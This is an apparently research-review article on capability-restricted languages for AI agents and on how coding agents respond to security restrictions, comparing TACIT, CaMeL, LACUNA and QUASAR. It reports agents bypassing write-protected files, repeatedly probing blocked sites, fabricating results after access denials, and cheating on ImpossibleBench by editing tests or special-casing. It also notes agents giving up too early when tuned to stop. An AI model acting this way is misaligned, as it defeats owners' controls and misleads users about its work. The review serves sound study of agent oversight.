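A program written entirely under these rules couldn't print its result, as the Scala consultancy VirtusLab points out. Agents therefore get selected effects back through a library that a person has reviewed and marked as safe. Agents can't mark their own code as safe. Some checks still happen at run time. For example, TACIT's library gives an agent access to one folder, and the library rejects a path outside that folder only when the program tries to use it.

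TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`. An agent can't read the contents, but it can pass a function to `map`, which applies the function to the hidden contents and wraps the result again. In one run, an agent tried to write secret text to a file this way:

```scala
val outFile = access("secrets/docs/security-recs.txt")
classifiedRecs.map { content =>
  outFile.write(content)
}
```

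The `map` method accepts only functions that use no capabilities. Here it requires the type `String -> Unit`, a function that takes text and returns nothing. But the agent's function writes to a file, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{outFile} Unit`. Because the types don't match, the compiler rejects the program before it can write anything, with an error message that names `outFile` as the disallowed capability.

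The agent may not have been trying to leak anything, since the file also seems to be in the secret folder. TACIT's `writeClassified` function saves wrapped data to a protected file, so an agent familiar with the library can finish the task without breaking the rule.

### How often do safe Scala programs work?

Odersky and colleagues tested three models on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Each model did every task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times by writing safe Scala. These are the shares of tasks solved:

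| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, safe Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, safe Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scores rose by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The researchers credit the compiler's error messages and the typed results that the Scala functions return. Being able to combine several operations in one program may also have helped, regardless of the language.

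Depending on the model and the domain, the agents had to retry between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of their snippets, usually once or twice.

Two errors kept recurring. One was leaving a dollar sign unescaped in an interpolated Scala string. The dollar sign introduces a variable there, so `s"costs $50"` is an error and the agent has to write `$$50`. This mistake would fail in any Scala program, with or without safe mode.

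The other error does come from safe mode. An agent looked up a list of reservations and used `null` for any lookup that failed:

```scala
try { getReservationDetails(reservationId) }
catch { case e: Exception => null }
```

It then filtered the list with `r != null && r.status.contains("cancelled")`. This works in ordinary Scala because the program checks for null before it reads the status, but the safe-mode compiler rejected it and required an explicit marker that the value wasn't null. A habit from the parent language caused the failure, much like the negative transfer from Python to Cangjie, but the error message described the fix and the agents recovered.

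On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 43.3 percent with ordinary tools and 41.7 percent through TACIT. The difference of five bugs could easily be chance. The agent used Scala to read, search and edit files, but it wrote the fixes in Python because the bugs are in Python projects. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well models write larger programs in safe Scala.

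### What these scores leave out

The customer-service tasks hardly tested the safety rules. The prompt listed the available functions but didn't mention what safe mode forbids, and none of the functions returned secret data. An agent could do most of the work by calling functions such as `getOrderDetails` and printing the results, which rarely involves a forbidden feature. The low retry rates mainly show that these models can write short, ordinary Scala programs.

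The comparison is also between safe Scala programs and tool calls, rather than between safe and unrestricted Scala, so a benefit from writing programs could hide a drop in performance caused by the restrictions.

A separate experiment tested whether `Classified` prevents leaks. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in 131 trials with `Classified` protecting the data. Without it, Claude revealed one in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The compiler blocks a leak whether or not the model understands the rules, so these results don't show that the models understood them. They also don't prove that TACIT can't be bypassed. Biały and Warchoł's (2026) description of their October 2026 talk, *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, mentions hacking exercises that used frontier AI to find exploits against it.

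### Working on data the agent can't see

Agents had to work within the restrictions much more in AgentDojo. This is a set of tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel, with malicious instructions planted in the data. In TACIT's version, functions that read emails, bank transactions or hotel reviews returned `Classified` data. The agent had to write code to handle contents it couldn't see, and its prompt explained at length how to do this.

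Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL's agents write a restricted Python in which they can't define their own functions. A special interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. One model writes the program, and a separate model without tools reads the untrusted text. Zhao and colleagues later ran their own system, LACUNA, on the same tasks. These are the shares of tasks each system completed:

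| Model and system | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% |

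With o4-mini, TACIT scored lower than CaMeL in all four domains, by more than 28 points in office work, so Odersky and colleagues are generous in describing the two systems' scores as comparable. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the results were mixed, except on travel tasks, where CaMeL did very badly. CaMeL's restricted Python can't be the whole reason, because o4-mini completed 74.3 percent of the same tasks in it. The CaMeL scores come from CaMeL's own paper, so the setups may differ.

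In TACIT, hiding data also hides errors from the agents. If a function inside `map` crashes, the error message could reveal part of the secret, so TACIT removes the message. The prompt includes a warning that such code will seem to have worked while the user sees an empty result. Agents can't repair mistakes they don't know about, which may have caused some of TACIT's failures.

CaMeL also increases token use. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a comparison of several defenses, the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense. Much of this increase probably comes from using two models and a long prompt, since leaving features out of Python shouldn't by itself make programs much longer.

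### Restricted Python compared with full Python

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's Python with a language built for security, because Python's exceptions and reflection make programs hard to check in advance. But a new language would be unfamiliar to models. In *QUASAR*, Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a language that can, among other things, collect an agent's permission requests and show them to the user together. Models struggled to write it because they had never seen it.

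The researchers therefore had models write a subset of Python, which a program then translated into QUASAR. The subset includes function calls, variables, `if` statements and `for` loops, but not classes. They compared three ways of getting GPT-5 to write programs for 1,000 questions about photographs and for 93 AgentDojo tasks:

| Method | Photo programs that ran | Photo answers correct | AgentDojo programs that ran | AgentDojo tasks correct |
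|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Python | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Subset described in the prompt | 97.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| Translator's errors returned | 99.5% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 67.7% |

This is the most direct measurement of how much a restriction hurts performance, because the model and the base language stayed the same. Describing the subset in the prompt lowered the score by 0.4 points on the photo questions and by one task out of 93 on AgentDojo. Returning errors to the model more than reversed these losses but required extra model calls. The translator finds these errors without running the program, so a failed attempt has no side effects.

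Smaller models had more trouble. Of GPT-4.1 nano's photo programs, 92 percent ran and 65 percent gave the right answer. Fine-tuning the model on 900 programs written by GPT-5 raised those figures to 99 and 71 percent. The study has no score for GPT-4.1 nano in unrestricted Python, so the subset may not have caused all of its failures.

The restrictions probably did so little harm because these tasks rarely need the missing features. As Mell and colleagues note, an agent's programs carry out actions and don't need the structure of complex software. Banning classes matters little in a ten-line program that searches an inbox, though banning loops would presumably matter much more.

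### A later Scala system did worse

In LACUNA, the model's code becomes part of a program that is already running. The surrounding program requires a value of a certain type, such as a list of numbers, and the model has to write code that produces one. That code can in turn call a model to write more code.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 90.0 percent of 392 τ²-bench tasks with ordinary tool calls and 76.0 percent with LACUNA. That is a 14-point gap, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The gap was widest in retail, where the score fell from 80.9 to 58.8 percent.

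The compiler rejected 22.4 percent of V4-Flash's retail snippets. With TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 had to retry only 1.57 percent of its snippets in the same domain. The gap doesn't seem to be due to V4-Flash being a weaker model, because with tool calls it did better in retail than V3.2 had.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little Scala in training. That may explain part of the gap, but TACIT's agents wrote Scala too, and GPT-5 solved almost as many LeetCode problems in Scala as in Java. A more important reason is probably that a single LACUNA snippet often has to combine tool results, values from earlier in the conversation and the shop's policies, and still return the right type. Capability tracking is optional in LACUNA, so many of the rejections were probably ordinary type errors.

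Compile errors don't explain all the lost tasks either. The compiler rejected only 3.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's retail snippets, but the model still solved fewer tasks with LACUNA (43.9 percent) than with tool calls (52.6 percent). In telecom support, the compiler rejected 89 percent of the model's snippets, and the model did badly with both methods.

On AgentDojo, though, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight comparisons above. Small differences in how a system prompts a model for code may matter as much as the language.

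### A checker that rejects safe programs

eBPF is a system for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance. A mistake there could crash the machine, so a checker called the verifier has to prove each program safe before the kernel runs it. Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C, but with strict limits. They have to check the bounds of every array, for example, and fit their temporary data into 512 bytes.

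The verifier also rejects many programs that are safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that programmers in popular projects made to get past it, and the original program was safe every time. In 27 cases, they had to break a large program into smaller ones. Scala's safe mode can be overcautious as well, as the null check showed, but there the message explained what to do.

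eBPF's messages are often much less helpful. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections. In 47 percent of them the error code was EINVAL, which means only "invalid argument", and the most common text message had nine different causes. In one case, a program checked that a network packet was long enough and then read a port number from it. The verifier rejected the reading step with `R5 invalid mem access 'scalar'`. The C code was correct, but the compiler had rearranged it in a way that hid the length check from the verifier.

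The researchers built a tool, bpfix, that works backwards through the verifier's log to find where the program lost the proof of safety. They then gave models 75 rejected programs to repair:

| Model | Repaired with the verifier's log | Repaired with bpfix's message |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

Clearer messages helped every model, but about half the repair attempts by the two larger models still failed. When given one more try, GLM 5.2 repaired roughly 50 programs with either kind of message.

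To count as a repair, a program had to pass later tests as well as the verifier. With the original log, Qwen3.6 wrote 31 programs that passed the verifier but failed later tests, and 19 that the verifier rejected.

### Why do models do so much better here than in rare languages?

Models probably do well in these restricted languages because they already know the base language. In Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie, most failures without help were syntax errors. But a safe-mode program is ordinary Scala with some features missing, and a program for QUASAR is ordinary Python, so the model already knows the grammar. Mell and colleagues provide the closest thing to a test of this explanation. They report that models struggled with raw QUASAR and did well with the Python subset, but they give no scores for raw QUASAR, so the size of the difference is unclear.

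Familiarity with the base language isn't enough. Models still have difficulty with eBPF, even though it is based on C, one of the best-known languages. Most of eBPF's rules concern what the verifier can prove about a program, so a model can't satisfy them just by avoiding a short list of features. Zheng and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 kinds of programming mistake behind the verifier's rejections were specific to eBPF.

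The agents in these Scala tests also got a description of every function they needed. Experiments with other unfamiliar libraries suggest the descriptions helped a lot, but no one has repeated the TACIT tests without them.

Short programs have fewer places to go wrong. This explanation is also untested, though builders of eBPF systems report difficulties with longer code. *MorphSched* (2026) has a model write schedulers, which decide which program gets the processor next. When the model wrote all the source files at once, it often invented names and produced files that didn't fit together, so it now writes an outline first and then smaller parts. *IteRate* (2026) has an agent write eBPF programs that adjust Wi-Fi speeds, and runs a quick check for five common mistakes before compiling them. Neither paper gives success rates for the same task done both in one piece and in parts.

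LACUNA's results hint at the same pattern. The compiler rejected 8.6 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's snippets in a research task with only two available functions, compared with 22.4 percent in retail. But the model could reason at length in the research task and not in retail, which may explain the difference.

Only one of these explanations, helpful error messages, has been tested in a controlled experiment, which covered repairs in eBPF. Error messages can't explain much of TACIT's success, because at least 92 percent of the snippets in every τ²-bench test needed no retry.

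The rare-language tests required complete algorithms, while a customer-service agent mostly looks things up and changes records. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the tasks rather than the languages. Researchers could easily measure how much safe mode itself lowers performance, because a single import line turns it on. They could run the same model on the same tasks with and without that line, ideally on programs long enough to need the features safe mode removes.

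## What do coding agents do when a restriction they were not told about stops them?

Most agents keep working. In the main test, a strict security policy that the agents were not told about cut their success rate on solvable tasks from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. Nearly all the extra failures were runs that used up their time or ended with a wrong result, and hardly any stopped early.

### Twelve agents under three policies

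Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich and colleagues published in August 2026, tested 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks from an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The tasks include compiling old programs, setting up servers and training small models. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 trials in total.

Under the loosest policy, the agent had administrator rights, could reach any website and could write to any folder. The middle policy took away only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also limited network traffic to 205 domains that developers commonly use, such as GitHub and PyPI, and made the system folders read-only. The agent could still write to its workspace and temporary folders. Before each trial, software checked that every restriction worked and that permitted operations still succeeded. The agent learned of the restrictions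 only through ordinary system errors.

These are operating-system restrictions, and agents may respond differently to the limits of an API or a language subset, where a compiler often reports which rule the code broke. The study covers only one benchmark and was funded by Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer. With three trials per task, small differences between agents mean little.

### How the runs ended

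The researchers first worked out which tasks were still solvable under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own sample solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote a new solution that stayed within the rules. The other seven had no permitted solution. This table covers the 82 solvable tasks:

| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
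| No restrictions | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights alone caused about three quarters of the drop. The network and folder limits added less than two points to it, perhaps because agents could usually find what they needed on a permitted site.

Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents rarely give up under restrictions, but they classified failed runs by how long they lasted. They counted a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95 percent of its time limit, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs at that task, and as a wrong solution otherwise. An agent that worked for half the time limit and then correctly reported that the system had blocked it would therefore count as a wrong solution. The figures do rule out a large increase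 in agents that quit at the first error.

The restrictions did little harm unless they broke the usual way of doing a task. On the 50 tasks whose sample solution still worked, the success rate fell from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, and successful runs used 70 percent more tokens than without the restrictions. An organization could therefore predict much of the damage from a new policy by running known solutions under it, without testing any agents.

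### Lost success and higher costs

Over all 89 tasks, every agent did worse and cost more under the strictest policy. The losses ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost increases from 16 to 167 percent. Here are six of the 12 agents, with the cost of one attempt at every task:

| Model | Success, no restrictions | Success, strictest | Cost, no restrictions | Cost, strictest | Part of the strictest cost spent on the seven impossible tasks |
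|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 | $47.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 | $7.21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | $316.44 | $375.30 | $54.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 | $7.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 | $1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 | $13.18 |

(The last column is the difference between the published costs for 89 and 82 tasks. Safety filters passed about 30 percent of Claude Fable 5's requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so its row describes a mixture of the two models.)

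Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. It spent $1.28 without restrictions on the seven tasks that were impossible under the strictest policy. Under that policy it spent $47.85 on them, which accounts for about 60 percent of its total cost increase. Evidently, it either didn't detect that these tasks had no permitted solution or didn't act on that information.

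Persistence may have helped Grok on the other 82 tasks, where its success rate fell by only 2.4 points, to 79.3 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol ended with the same success rate on those tasks while its costs rose by 24 percent, compared with 68 percent for Grok, so spending much more was not the only way to cope with the restrictions.

The researchers also swapped the harnesses of Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Grok's costs still doubled under the strictest policy, so its high costs seem to come mainly from the model. But the harness greatly affects success. Luna solved 71.9 percent of the tasks in Codex without restrictions, but only 34.5 percent in Grok's harness.

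### Counting denials

Among trials with complete logs, a third of those under the strictest policy recorded at least one denial. Only 2,051 of the 3,204 trials had complete logs, and logs from long sessions were often cut short. Grok, the agent that spent the most extra money, is badly underrepresented in the denial counts because only 213 of its 801 trials across all three policies had complete logs.

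| Type of restriction | Trials with at least one denial | Total denials | Average per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Read-only folders | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The researchers estimate that 62 percent of all network denials were repeat requests to a site that the system had already blocked in the same trial. One trial recorded 171 network denials. These repeats may not all be persistent probing by the model, because package installers may have made an unknown share of them as automatic retries.

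Without the repeats, about four denials remain per affected trial, each for a different site, which is reasonable for an agent that can find a permitted site only by trying. The agents never repeated an operation after an error about administrator rights or a read-only folder. They may have understood that those errors were final, or the difference may be that installers don't automatically retry after them.

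On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, failed trials averaged 5.9 denials and successful ones 2.2. Harder tasks may produce more denials and more failures, so this difference doesn't show that the denials caused the failures. An agent that guesses the policy correctly and never tries anything forbidden leaves no denials in the log.

### Building another route

Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions, to find out where the extra money went. The tasks were to compile CompCert, a C compiler, and to train an image classifier with Caffe, an old machine-learning framework. The restrictions roughly tripled the typical cost of a run on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84 percent for CompCert but fell from 90 to 29 percent for Caffe.

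The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97 percent of the extra cost to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked method and either compiled its tools from source or found a substitute for data it couldn't download. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

For these workarounds, the agents used sites that the policy allowed and folders they had permission to change, so the results are not evidence of evasion. The researchers' own solutions work the same way. One task needs an R package from CRAN, which the policy blocks, so their solution downloads identical source code from a GitHub mirror.

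A real security team might object to the download from GitHub if it had blocked CRAN because it didn't trust CRAN's packages. The download would comply with the list of permitted sites but defeat its purpose. An agent that sees only a 403 error can't know why CRAN was blocked.

Permission errors are ambiguous in the same way. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models tasks in which the operating system refused access to something they needed. In the standard version, the models also couldn't change the permissions. DeepSeek-V4 got the right answer in 9.7 percent of these runs, but in 81.9 percent when the researchers let it change the permissions. Changing them was a legitimate repair in this test, but it could be a violation on a system whose owner had locked the file deliberately.

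### Tasks with no permitted solution

Six of the seven impossible tasks in Boundary-Bench require the agent to write to a read-only system folder. Two need a program in `/usr/local/bin`, two need Python packages in the system-wide installation, and two need settings and log files under `/etc` and `/var`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a website the policy blocks, and no permitted site has a copy.

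Agents were denied at least once in about 68 percent of trials on tasks whose sample solution no longer worked, compared with 14 percent on tasks whose sample solution still did. The task of building and installing the graphics program POV-Ray had the most denials, at 693.

The most useful response to such a task is probably to build the program in the workspace and report that the system blocked the final step. This earns no credit on the benchmark, and Davidovich and colleagues do not report how often agents did it. A company that judged agents only by these scores would have no reason to prefer one that explains the problem over one that tries for an hour and fails.

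Some checks have the opposite problem and reject valid work. The researchers corrected the checks for five tasks, including the SQLite task, where agents had built the program in a folder that the test didn't search. A second correction raised the success rate on another task from 0 to 19.4 percent, and the other three changed nothing. The losses given above for individual agents come from the original checks, so they are slightly too high.

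One of the three unchanged tasks needs a statistics package for R. The agents used it to compute correct estimates in 34 of 36 trials, but all 36 trials failed because a new R session couldn't load the package. As a workaround, each agent had put it in a private folder that only the agent's own script could find. The researchers' own solution adds a small script that points any R session to the package.

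### Recognizing a block without stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether agents fail to notice that they are blocked or notice and continue anyway, which Boundary-Bench can't show. Its test, ImpasseBench, consisted of 102 Python bug-fixing tasks with obstacles the agents weren't told about, such as a full disk or source files that only an administrator can change. Each agent had up to 80 steps and could end honestly at any time by marking its work as unverified.

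For each obstacle, the researchers defined the point at which an agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. With locked source files, for example, an agent reached that point once an edit had been refused and it had then either checked who owned the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. The researchers counted every command or edit that the model requested after that point. A command that ran an installer counted once, even if the installer retried several times.

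With the six obstacles that required outside help, agents reached that point in 98.6 percent of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more requests on average. A third of all runs used the entire 80 steps, and about half ended with the work marked as unverified. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Bugs fixed with no obstacle | Requests after the evidence was sufficient | Runs that used all 80 steps | Runs that ended marked as unverified |
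|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 96.5% |

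Qwen3-Coder 30B fixed the fewest bugs when nothing blocked it, but it was the most likely to end by marking its work as unverified, so stopping doesn't depend simply on programming skill. The rest of a report marked this way could still be inaccurate. Under 4 percent of runs included attempts to get past an obstacle by improper means.

In one version, the service that ran the agent's commands permanently stopped responding. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made more than 70 further requests on average. About 79 percent of Kimi's requests exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6 percent of Haiku's. Kimi was clearly probing, and much of Haiku's activity may have been probing too, since the commands it reworded didn't necessarily try new ideas.

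A related experiment also suggests that agents find it easier to notice an obstacle than to respond to it properly. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, changed Terminal-Bench tasks so that an agent couldn't or shouldn't complete them. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, had instructions for abandoning a task. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also abandoned the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26.

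### Invented results

A blocked agent can also make up an answer instead of disclosing the problem. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, when the operating system refused agents access, they gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3 percent of runs. They reported the failure or gave no answer in 78.1 percent, and found the right answer another way in the remaining 6.6 percent.

Agents invented answers much more often when a tool returned only part of the data without an error. In those runs, 38.3 percent of final answers were wrong but stated as fact. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. A clear refusal is therefore safer than a restriction that silently removes some results, at least for agents like these. The four models included two old Llama models, which did worst overall, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also invented answers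 in 19 percent of all runs with a fault.

Retrying did not seem to lead agents to invent answers. When no retry could fix the fault, agents that repeated a failing call at least three times invented an answer in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for agents that repeated it at most once. Repetition wastes time, but it may also mean the agent has noticed something wrong.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found more fabrication in a very small test. A coding agent had to download data, write a results file and run tests on it, but the data service refused access. The agent attempted six tasks with each of two Qwen3 models, which had 8 and 32 billion parameters. In 5 of the 12 runs it wrote a results file without having received any data, so it must have made up the results. The smaller model contacted the service an average of 7.7 times per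 run, and the larger one 3.8 times.

### Does an explanation help?

Boundary-Bench doesn't test agents that know the rules, so it can't show how much of the lost success and extra cost comes from the restrictions and how much from having to discover them. Several other experiments suggest that explaining a failure would help.

Woo and colleagues repeated their test with software that recognized the refusal and added a note for the model. The note said "This cannot be fixed by retrying or by changing the arguments" and told the model to inform the user. In all 12 runs, the agent made a single request, reported the problem and wrote no results file. This shows that the models could follow the advice, but it doesn't show whether they could work out for themselves that the refusal was permanent.

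The position of such a note can matter as much as its wording. In a separate test on errors that the agent couldn't fix, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped 95 percent of the time without a note. When the software deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's original request, the model stopped only 2 percent of the time. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

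A general instruction is weaker but easier to provide. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values, the rate of invented answers after permission errors fell from 15 to 6 percent. The instruction didn't help when a tool returned partial data, because the agents didn't notice that anything was missing.

General warnings also help agents work around failures. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks with simulated tools. In one version, a tool failed permanently with a clear error, and the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool or, if there was none, stop. A warning that tools might fail, with advice on how to recover, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 27.0 to 39.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 30.0 to 42.5 percent. Both remained well below the 71 to 77 percent they achieved when nothing failed.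 A list of what a policy permits might help more because it is more specific than this warning, but the study tested broken tools rather than rules.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) recommends telling agents about their restrictions because the small models it describes sometimes sent the same refused command repeatedly, as if the refusal were a technical fault.

Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. In ImpasseBench, Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a human for help and told agents to use it for lasting problems they couldn't fix. The share of runs that used all 80 steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the number of requests agents made after they had sufficient evidence of such a problem fell from about 39 to 17.5. The effect depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82 percent of runs with a lasting obstacle, compared with only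 20 percent for Qwen3-Coder 30B.

Encouraging agents to stop can make them give up too soon. In ten runs, the agent asked for help and submitted no fix, although the obstacle would have cleared after two failed requests. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent. *Agentic Self-Awareness*, a paper by Salesforce researchers, reports a larger effect. Adjusting a harness only to make an agent stop on impossible customer-service tasks lowered the agent's success rate on new, possible tasks from 59.4 to 28.1 percent. When the researchers also rewarded the agent for completing possible tasks, the rate stayed at 59.4 percent.

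## Do models keep to restrictions they are told about?

Models usually keep to restrictions they are told about, and a written rule can greatly change an agent's behavior. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave three agents a task that required editing a write-protected file. Without a stated rule, each agent bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited this, two agents never did it and the third did it in 13 sessions. Models are less reliable when a rule conflicts with how they usually write code, or when they can't reach their goal without breaking the rule.

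### Banning a technique

An early test of stated bans is NeoCoder, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, built from 199 easy programming-contest problems. They call their method denial prompting:

1. GPT-4 solves a problem.
2. GPT-4 lists the techniques in its solution, such as a `for` loop or an `if` statement.
3. The researchers' software picks one at random and adds a ban on it to the problem.
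4. GPT-4 tries again, and the cycle repeats until the problem has up to five bans.

Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers. A programmer who can't use a `for` loop can still write `sum(numbers)`, but a second ban might rule that out too. The bans are only words in the prompt, so a program that ignores them still runs. These are GPT-4's results on the finished problems:

| Number of bans | Passed the tests | Kept every ban | Did both |
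|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

Without bans, GPT-4's pass rate was about 16 percent. With three bans, fewer than a third of the programs that passed the tests also followed the rules, so a benchmark that only runs tests would count mostly rule-breaking programs as successes.

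GPT-4 is now very old, and the test itself may have caused some of these failures. The software chose bans at random without checking that the problem could still be solved. GPT-4 also judged which techniques each program used, and in a trial it found 94 percent of the ones a human programmer found. A successor to this test, *CreativeBench* (2026), instead has a model write six or seven cumulative bans for each problem and tells it to keep the problem solvable.

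Newer models still tend to break rules that go against their habits. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that put a web page's styling directly in the code, although the prompt required a separate style file. Changing the format of the rules made no consistent difference, so these failures probably came from habit, as with language subsets, rather than misunderstanding. One task also had contradictory rules, requiring both a separate style file and a single-file answer.

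A model may be unable to apply a rule even when the prompt states it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of poker rather than code, adding the decision rule to the prompt did not reliably make any of three models follow it. Claude Haiku often misapplied it.

### Many rules at once

Real projects usually have many rules, and an agent can follow most of them and still break one. *ANCHOR* (2026) gives agents tasks in existing projects, each with a checklist of constraints on how to write the code. With the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 37.4 percent of the tasks but met the whole checklist in 12.3 percent. In the benchmark's overall results, the gap between these two rates was 24.6 points, so agents completed at least that share of tasks without meeting every constraint.

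Adding the constraints changed the agents' task completion by an average of only 0.7 points in the main comparison. The effect may have been small partly because the agents didn't follow all of the constraints. The result for QUASAR's Python subset was similar, although there a translator rejected programs that broke the restrictions.

A ban on one action is easier to measure. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) measured how often agents tried to run tests while repairing software after being told not to. Codex almost never tried. Claude Code tried an average of 0.76 to 0.79 times per task, compared with about five runs without the ban. OpenCode averaged 0.77 attempts per task on one set of bugs and never tried on another. A few sessions with many attempts could account for much of an average, but the results show that the same instruction can be almost perfectly effective with one agent and only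 partly effective with another.

Many projects keep their rules in a context file, which the harness gives to the agent at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked code that agents had contributed to real projects against explicit instructions in these files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into ones they followed consistently and ones they almost never followed. A project's owner can't assume that an agent will follow a rule just because it follows the others in the same file.

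### When passing the tests means breaking a rule

In the tests above, an agent could usually follow the rules and still finish the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made this impossible by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task's description. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, the change could look like this:

```python
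assert is_prime(7)        # original test
assert not is_prime(7)    # altered test
```

A correct program fails the altered test, so any program that passes has broken the specification. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions prohibited, and others added a special case to their code for the number in the test. The researchers count both as cheating.

The benchmark has 349 bug-fixing tasks from real projects and 103 contest problems. Each task has two versions, one with a single incorrect test and one with two tests that contradict each other. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the real-project tasks with an incorrect test and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 percent of the contest problems with an incorrect test.

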